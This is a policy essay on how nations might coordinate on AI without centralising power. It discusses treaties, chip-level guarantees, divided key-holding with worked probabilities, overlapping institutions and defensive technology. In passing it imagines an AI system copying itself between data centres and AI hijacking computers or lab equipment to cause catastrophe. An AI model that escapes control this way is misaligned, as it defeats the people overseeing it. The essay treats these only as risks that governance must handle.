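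## Can nations coordinate enough without centralising power?

Coordination is different from centralisation of power, though debates over AI often treat them as the same thing. States coordinate when each adjusts its actions to a common plan. Power is more centralised the more one body can do without the consent of others, and the harder it is for them to undo what it does. If nations can coordinate closely without much centralisation, the fear of tyranny is a reason to design agreements carefully rather than to do without them.

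### Close coordination with a weak centre

Nearly every country has cut its use of ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, but no international body owns or can close a chemical factory. Governments carry out the treaty through their own laws and trade restrictions. Concentrated power did not ensure coordination during the Cold War, when two governments controlled almost all the world's nuclear weapons and had built more than 60,000 warheads between them by the mid-1980s.

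Something similar could happen with AI. Forethought thinks that merging the Western AGI projects into one would probably intensify the race with China.

| | Little central power | Much central power |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals coordinate loosely | The AI summits since 2023 | A merged Western AGI project racing against China |
| Rivals coordinate closely | The Montreal Protocol | The Baruch Plan, which governments never adopted |

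*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines centralisation as how much of the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of issues takes place within a single institution. By this measure, trade is highly centralised because the World Trade Organization (WTO) covers most of it, whereas environmental policy is split among hundreds of treaties. But the WTO relies on its members to punish one another for breaking its rules, so an institution can cover most of a policy area and still have little power of its own.

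A rule can also coordinate states without giving any official much discretion. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a proposed security processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case with an AI chip, that could prove how the chip had been used or block some uses. They distinguish fixed rules, which bind every user equally and predictably, from discretionary enforcement, which lets someone restrict a particular user's chips or switch them off. A fixed rule against training runs above a certain size could restrain countries as firmly as an official with the power to switch off their chips, but nobody could use it to punish one country while sparing another.

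It is hard to coordinate without centralising power when punishment would come too late. The ozone layer thinned slowly, so members of the Montreal Protocol had years to respond if one of them cheated. If a state could gain a decisive lead within months by breaking an AI agreement, somebody would need the authority and the means to stop it before then. It is also hard when members share a source of power. A joint project that owned a superintelligent system could use it against others, however modest the project's charter, whereas a body that keeps a register of chips has little it could use that way.

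### Controlling fewer things

Most plans for an international AI project would give it control of all training above some amount of computing power, including training a model for cancer screening. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests a smaller monopoly. It would cover only training runs above the threshold that aim to build AI capable of meaningfully automating AI research or chip design, or of producing other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train large models for other purposes, and governments would subsidise the most helpful ones, such as models that forecast dangers or find treaties that benefit both sides.

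A government could enforce a ban on certain AI systems by requiring licences, which it would grant to companies that accept oversight and agree not to work on automating AI research. It could instead outlaw those systems without requiring licences. Licensing is more restrictive, but a simple prohibition is riskier because inspectors might discover a breach only after training. Very large training runs are so expensive that either rule would apply to only a handful of companies, and supervisors could work inside each of them. Forethought thinks the law would not have to define every forbidden ability precisely, just as laws against financial fraud do not describe every fraud.

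The smaller monopoly would give outsiders less reason to race, since they could still buy or build most kinds of advanced AI. But its boundary is hard to draw, because a model that is very good at writing software will probably be useful for AI research too, whatever its developer intended. Forethought acknowledges that the rules might miss a dangerous ability, or that someone might add a forbidden ability to a permitted model with further training.

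Each of these gaps is a reason to expand the monopoly. It might first cover models that automate research, then general programming models, then further training by customers, and then smaller training runs as algorithms improve. The ban on superintelligence that Scher and colleagues propose already covers research as well as computing power, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed.

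Other international bodies have expanded beyond their original tasks. Governments created the International Monetary Fund in 1944 largely to support a system of fixed exchange rates. That system collapsed in the early 1970s, and the Fund went on to attach conditions to its loans that required extensive changes to borrowers' domestic policies. A treaty creating an AI body could require every member to ratify any extension of that body's mandate. This would prevent the body from expanding its own powers, but it would slow its response to dangers its founders had not foreseen.

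A mandate can also be narrow because members make only a few decisions jointly. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) defends the Intelsat-style plan for AGI on the grounds that a project needing allies' agreement on only a few decisions would be quicker and easier for Washington to accept. But this leaves the rest of the power with the project's strongest member.

Another proposal would centralise only pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. A single project would do the largest pre-training runs and test the results for catastrophic risks, and could do no other business. More than five private companies would adapt its models, build products and compete to sell them. The project could not charge the public monopoly prices or use its profits for political lobbying. Western developers would also no longer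 race one another to do bigger runs.

This arrangement would spread the commercial benefits, but it might leave the most dangerous capability with the central project. To test whether its models could do AI research, the project would have to train some of them to do it, and it could then use those models to develop the next one. Later training also accounts for a growing share of a model's ability, so the companies could keep racing at that stage. Forethought, which mentions a similar division of labour, points out that such limits on a single project are a matter of policy. A government could reverse them more easily than it could undo real competition between companies that have to sell good products to survive.

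### Dividing the keys

Even a body with a narrow mandate could abuse its powers. One remedy is to divide each power among several holders who must agree before using it. This makes abuse less likely, but it also makes necessary action easier to block.

An example with invented numbers shows the tradeoff. Suppose each holder has a 20% chance of supporting an abuse of power and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a needed action. If three holders decide independently and all must agree, the chance of abuse is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, but the chance that at least one blocks a needed action is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. If only two of the three must agree, the chance of abuse is 10.4% and the chance of a wrongful block is 2.8%.

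The last two columns of the table show the case where the holders decide independently only half the time. The rest of the time they all act as one, perhaps because the same government controls them.

| Who must agree | Abuse, if independent | Wrongful block, if independent | Abuse, if often acting as one | Wrongful block, if often acting as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
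| All three holders | 0.8% | 27.1% | 10.4% | 18.6% |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 15.2% | 6.4% |
| Any six of nine | 0.3% | 0.8% | 10.2% | 5.4% |

If the holders are independent, requiring six of nine to agree is much better on both counts than relying on a single holder. Forethought uses this kind of reasoning when it argues that few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so the median leader in a coalition is less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. But if the holders act as a bloc half the time, the risk of abuse cannot fall below 10%, however many there are, and if they always do, nine holders are no safer than one.

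Key holders can lose their independence in several ways. A powerful ally may put pressure on all of them, or a spy may steal all their keys through a flaw in software they share. They might also all take advice from the same AI system. A treaty that gave keys to nine close allies could therefore offer much less protection than one that gave them to nine independent holders.

Rivals are the least likely to conspire, and Aarne and Petrie's chip designs rely on this. Two opposing blocs would each make their own version of the security processor, and everything would pass through both. If the outputs did not match, the device would lock. The blocs could also make separate protective cases, one inside the other. Countries in neither bloc could trust the chip as long as they believed the two blocs were not colluding. The duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of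 the chip's cost, which Aarne and Petrie consider bearable.

However, rivals are more likely to refuse each other. If the chance that each holder wrongly blocks an action rises from 10% to 30%, three holders who must all agree will deadlock about 66% of the time. In an emergency, such as an AI system copying itself between data centres, a deadlock could be as harmful as an abuse of power.

The harm from a deadlock depends on what happens when nobody acts. In *d/acc* (2025), an essay on defensive technology, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposes that industrial AI chips should run only if three major international bodies sign an approval every week. At least one body would have to be independent of any military. If any of them did not sign, the chips would stop. Buterin wants it to be possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical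 moment, to give people time to prepare.

Under this rule, all three bodies must sign to keep the chips running, so any one of them can stop the chips. With the numbers from the worked example, if each body had a 20% chance of wrongly signing, a dangerous system would keep its chips only 0.8% of the time. But there would be a 27.1% chance of a needless shutdown. Buterin's design reduces the temptation to cause a shutdown because a signature covers every chip or none. A government that got a body to withhold its signature would shut down its own country's data centres too, and no army could get an exemption for its chips alone.

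The power to rewrite the rules also needs to be divided. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes options for who could hold it, from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring consent from every approver or only a supermajority. They also discuss updates that expire, and a baseline set of rules that would serve as a fallback and a bill of rights. If the baseline allowed ordinary uses and blocked the most dangerous ones, a disagreement over new rules would do less damage.

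Expiry dates can limit an institution's power in the same way, because the institution must periodically regain its members' consent. But they also create more chances for deadlock. If all three holders must renew a useful agreement, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing each time, the agreement has a 39% chance of surviving three renewals. If only two of the three must renew it, the chance is 92%.

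Keys also protect only the equipment that requires them. Aarne and Petrie accept that, at least initially, nobody could assume the sealed cases were perfectly tamper-proof against an owner with unrestricted access. States would therefore still need inspections and a register of chips. An international body would have to organise some of this, but it would not need the power to decide how anyone used the chips.

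### Several institutions instead of one

States can also divide governance by subject. A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions with different members and purposes, none of which has authority over the rest. Climate policy works this way, with a UN convention, a scientific panel, development banks and coalitions of cities and companies. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that AI governance will also take this form. It lists four tasks for such a system: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and protecting collective security.

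The paper gives three reasons why this would suit AI. Governments have to make progress on several problems at once, and one institution could not easily handle them all. They can bring together different countries for different problems, so China could join talks on accidents even if it stays out of a democratic alliance's standards body. And they can start with informal promises when they cannot agree on a treaty. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, also concludes that no single arrangement will be enough for AI.

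Smaller groups of countries can reach agreement much faster. Cihon and colleagues note that in 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A large institution may also have to weaken its rules to attract members. Negotiators of the Paris Agreement on climate change left out most legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States later withdrew anyway.

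Separate institutions are also less likely to fail together, which especially helps them spot danger. If three institutions each had an independent 70% chance of noticing an incident, at least one would notice it 97% of the time, and none would need power over the others.

But separate bodies can work against one another. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of chemicals that destroy ozone. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, so the protocol was worsening climate change, which other treaties were meant to limit. Governments did not resolve the conflict until the 2010s. Attending many separate meetings also costs more, so poor countries have to choose among them, while rich countries and large companies can send experts to them all.

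Governments can also take a question to whichever body is likely to give the answer they want. Scholars call this forum shopping, and it mostly favours powerful countries. For example, developing countries wanted a UN trade body to deal with patents and other intellectual property. Rich countries pushed the issue to a different UN agency and then to the WTO, although developing countries protested. In AI, a government that disliked a strict safety body could work through a weaker one and still claim to be cooperating.

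Forum shopping sometimes helps. Campaigners frustrated by slow talks on landmines backed separate negotiations, which led to a ban in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the ban still led to the removal of mines from many other countries. A ban on superintelligence, however, would achieve very little without the United States and China.

Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed central institution could be better than fragmentation, but a bad one could be worse, because it would be hard to replace and would block a better one. They recommend watching whether the existing bodies contradict one another, work together and fill gaps in the rules. Separate trade agreements did come together in the WTO, but this took almost half a century. They also warn that the real obstacle may be conflict between great powers, which no arrangement of institutions would remove.

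The Carnegie Endowment suggests that governments agree on shared principles early to reduce gaps and contradictions. That should work reasonably well for standards, research and warnings, where a missing member usually makes the system only somewhat worse. It would do less for a limit on frontier training, because a developer could get around it through a single gap.

### Having less to prevent

Better defences would reduce the number of dangerous actions that anyone has to stop, whereas the other approaches all try to stop such actions with less central power. Buterin calls his version of this idea "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means that people should speed up protective technologies more than those that help attackers. He argues that free societies do best where defence is easy, and that where attack is easy, people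 either fight until the strongest takes over or accept a permanent protector.

His main example is a future pandemic. People carry devices that detect a new virus in the air, most buildings filter their air, and researchers publish instructions for a vaccine within weeks. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and filters cut this to 1.5. If masks and staying at home cut it by another 40%, each case leads to 0.9 new ones and the outbreak dies out. Nobody has to find the virus's maker in advance, so the case for watching everyone is weaker.

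Buterin also distrusts central authorities because they can be dangerous themselves. He criticises the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that Covid spread through the air. Air filters and secure software protect people even when the authorities are wrong. He would make owners of computers or laboratory equipment legally liable if an AI system hijacked their equipment to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. This would require courts, but no international body with power over AI developers.

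Good defences still need coordination, because no company can charge everyone who benefits from a published vaccine design. But a fund that pays for such work is much less dangerous than an agency that can shut down laboratories. Nations can also share some defences without losing anything. A rival's air filters threaten nobody, although its missile shield might, because the shield could protect the rival from retaliation if it struck first.

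The critics Buterin takes most seriously argue that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is too little time to rebuild the world's software and ventilation first, so somebody has to slow the dangerous technology down. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes how, if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, their ability to design weapons or attack computers may grow so fast that governments recognise the threat too late to prepare defences.

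Buterin's plan also needs builders to choose defensive technology even when something more dangerous would pay better. A forum post, *reply to vitalik on d acc*, objects that the plan relies on social approval to reward that choice, and that later generations may respond to different incentives. Liability and public funding would help correct the incentives, but both depend on governments that are themselves tempted to build weapons.

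Aarne and Petrie are more hopeful about the balance between attack and defence. They expect whoever has the most computing power to have the most capable models, and to be able to use them to develop defences against an attack before weaker actors can carry it out. This argument is strongest when the threat comes from criminals and small groups. The leader's advantage doesn't protect anyone if the leader itself loses control or abuses its power, and everyone else's safety depends on its willingness to share.

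Buterin accepts that defence alone may not be enough if AI arrives quickly, so he would consider the weekly signatures. He regards both liability and the hardware pause as stopgaps. He estimates that what requires a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. A pause would therefore be worthwhile mainly if people used the time to build defences that would still work afterwards.

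### What sets the minimum

The minimum centralisation needed depends first on how many actors can build a dangerous AI system. Two countries can inspect each other directly, but ten countries form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a shared inspectorate soon becomes far more practical than separate arrangements. The inspectorate doesn't need the power to punish anyone. But if private groups in every country can build such a system, each government needs power over its own population, and other governments need a way to deal with any that fail to use it. The number of possible builders will grow as dangerous AI needs fewer chips.

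States can wait to consult each other only if the harm spreads slowly enough. Suppose it takes two weeks to detect a breach, three weeks to agree on a response and one week to carry it out. Independent governments can cope if the damage becomes irreversible after four months, but not if it becomes irreversible after five weeks. In the faster case, they could give an official the power to act at once or agree on an automatic response in advance. The automatic response leaves them more discretion, but it will do harm if they choose the trigger badly.

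One proposal in Forethought's series is for the United States to pause frontier development for a month when AI passes agreed capability thresholds, and to call other nations together to draft treaties. No permanent authority would have to run the world's AI in the meantime. Forethought admits it is unclear whether the enforcement and technical details would work, and a month would be very little time for governments that had not already prepared drafts.

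Finally, states need less central power when they can see whether others are complying, because each can then decide for itself whether to keep its promise or retaliate. If a violation looks like ordinary work from outside, an inspector needs the right to go in. Checks that reveal only whether a state is complying would limit what else the inspector learns.

Frontier training still involves few countries and mostly large, visible sites, so the United States and China could restrain much of it without submitting to a world executive. They could use mutual inspection, divided control over the largest training runs and a pause agreed in advance. These measures would no longer be enough if small groups could build equally dangerous systems on ordinary computers. Governments would then need either much stronger defences, which they would have to start building years in advance, or much more intrusive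 powers.
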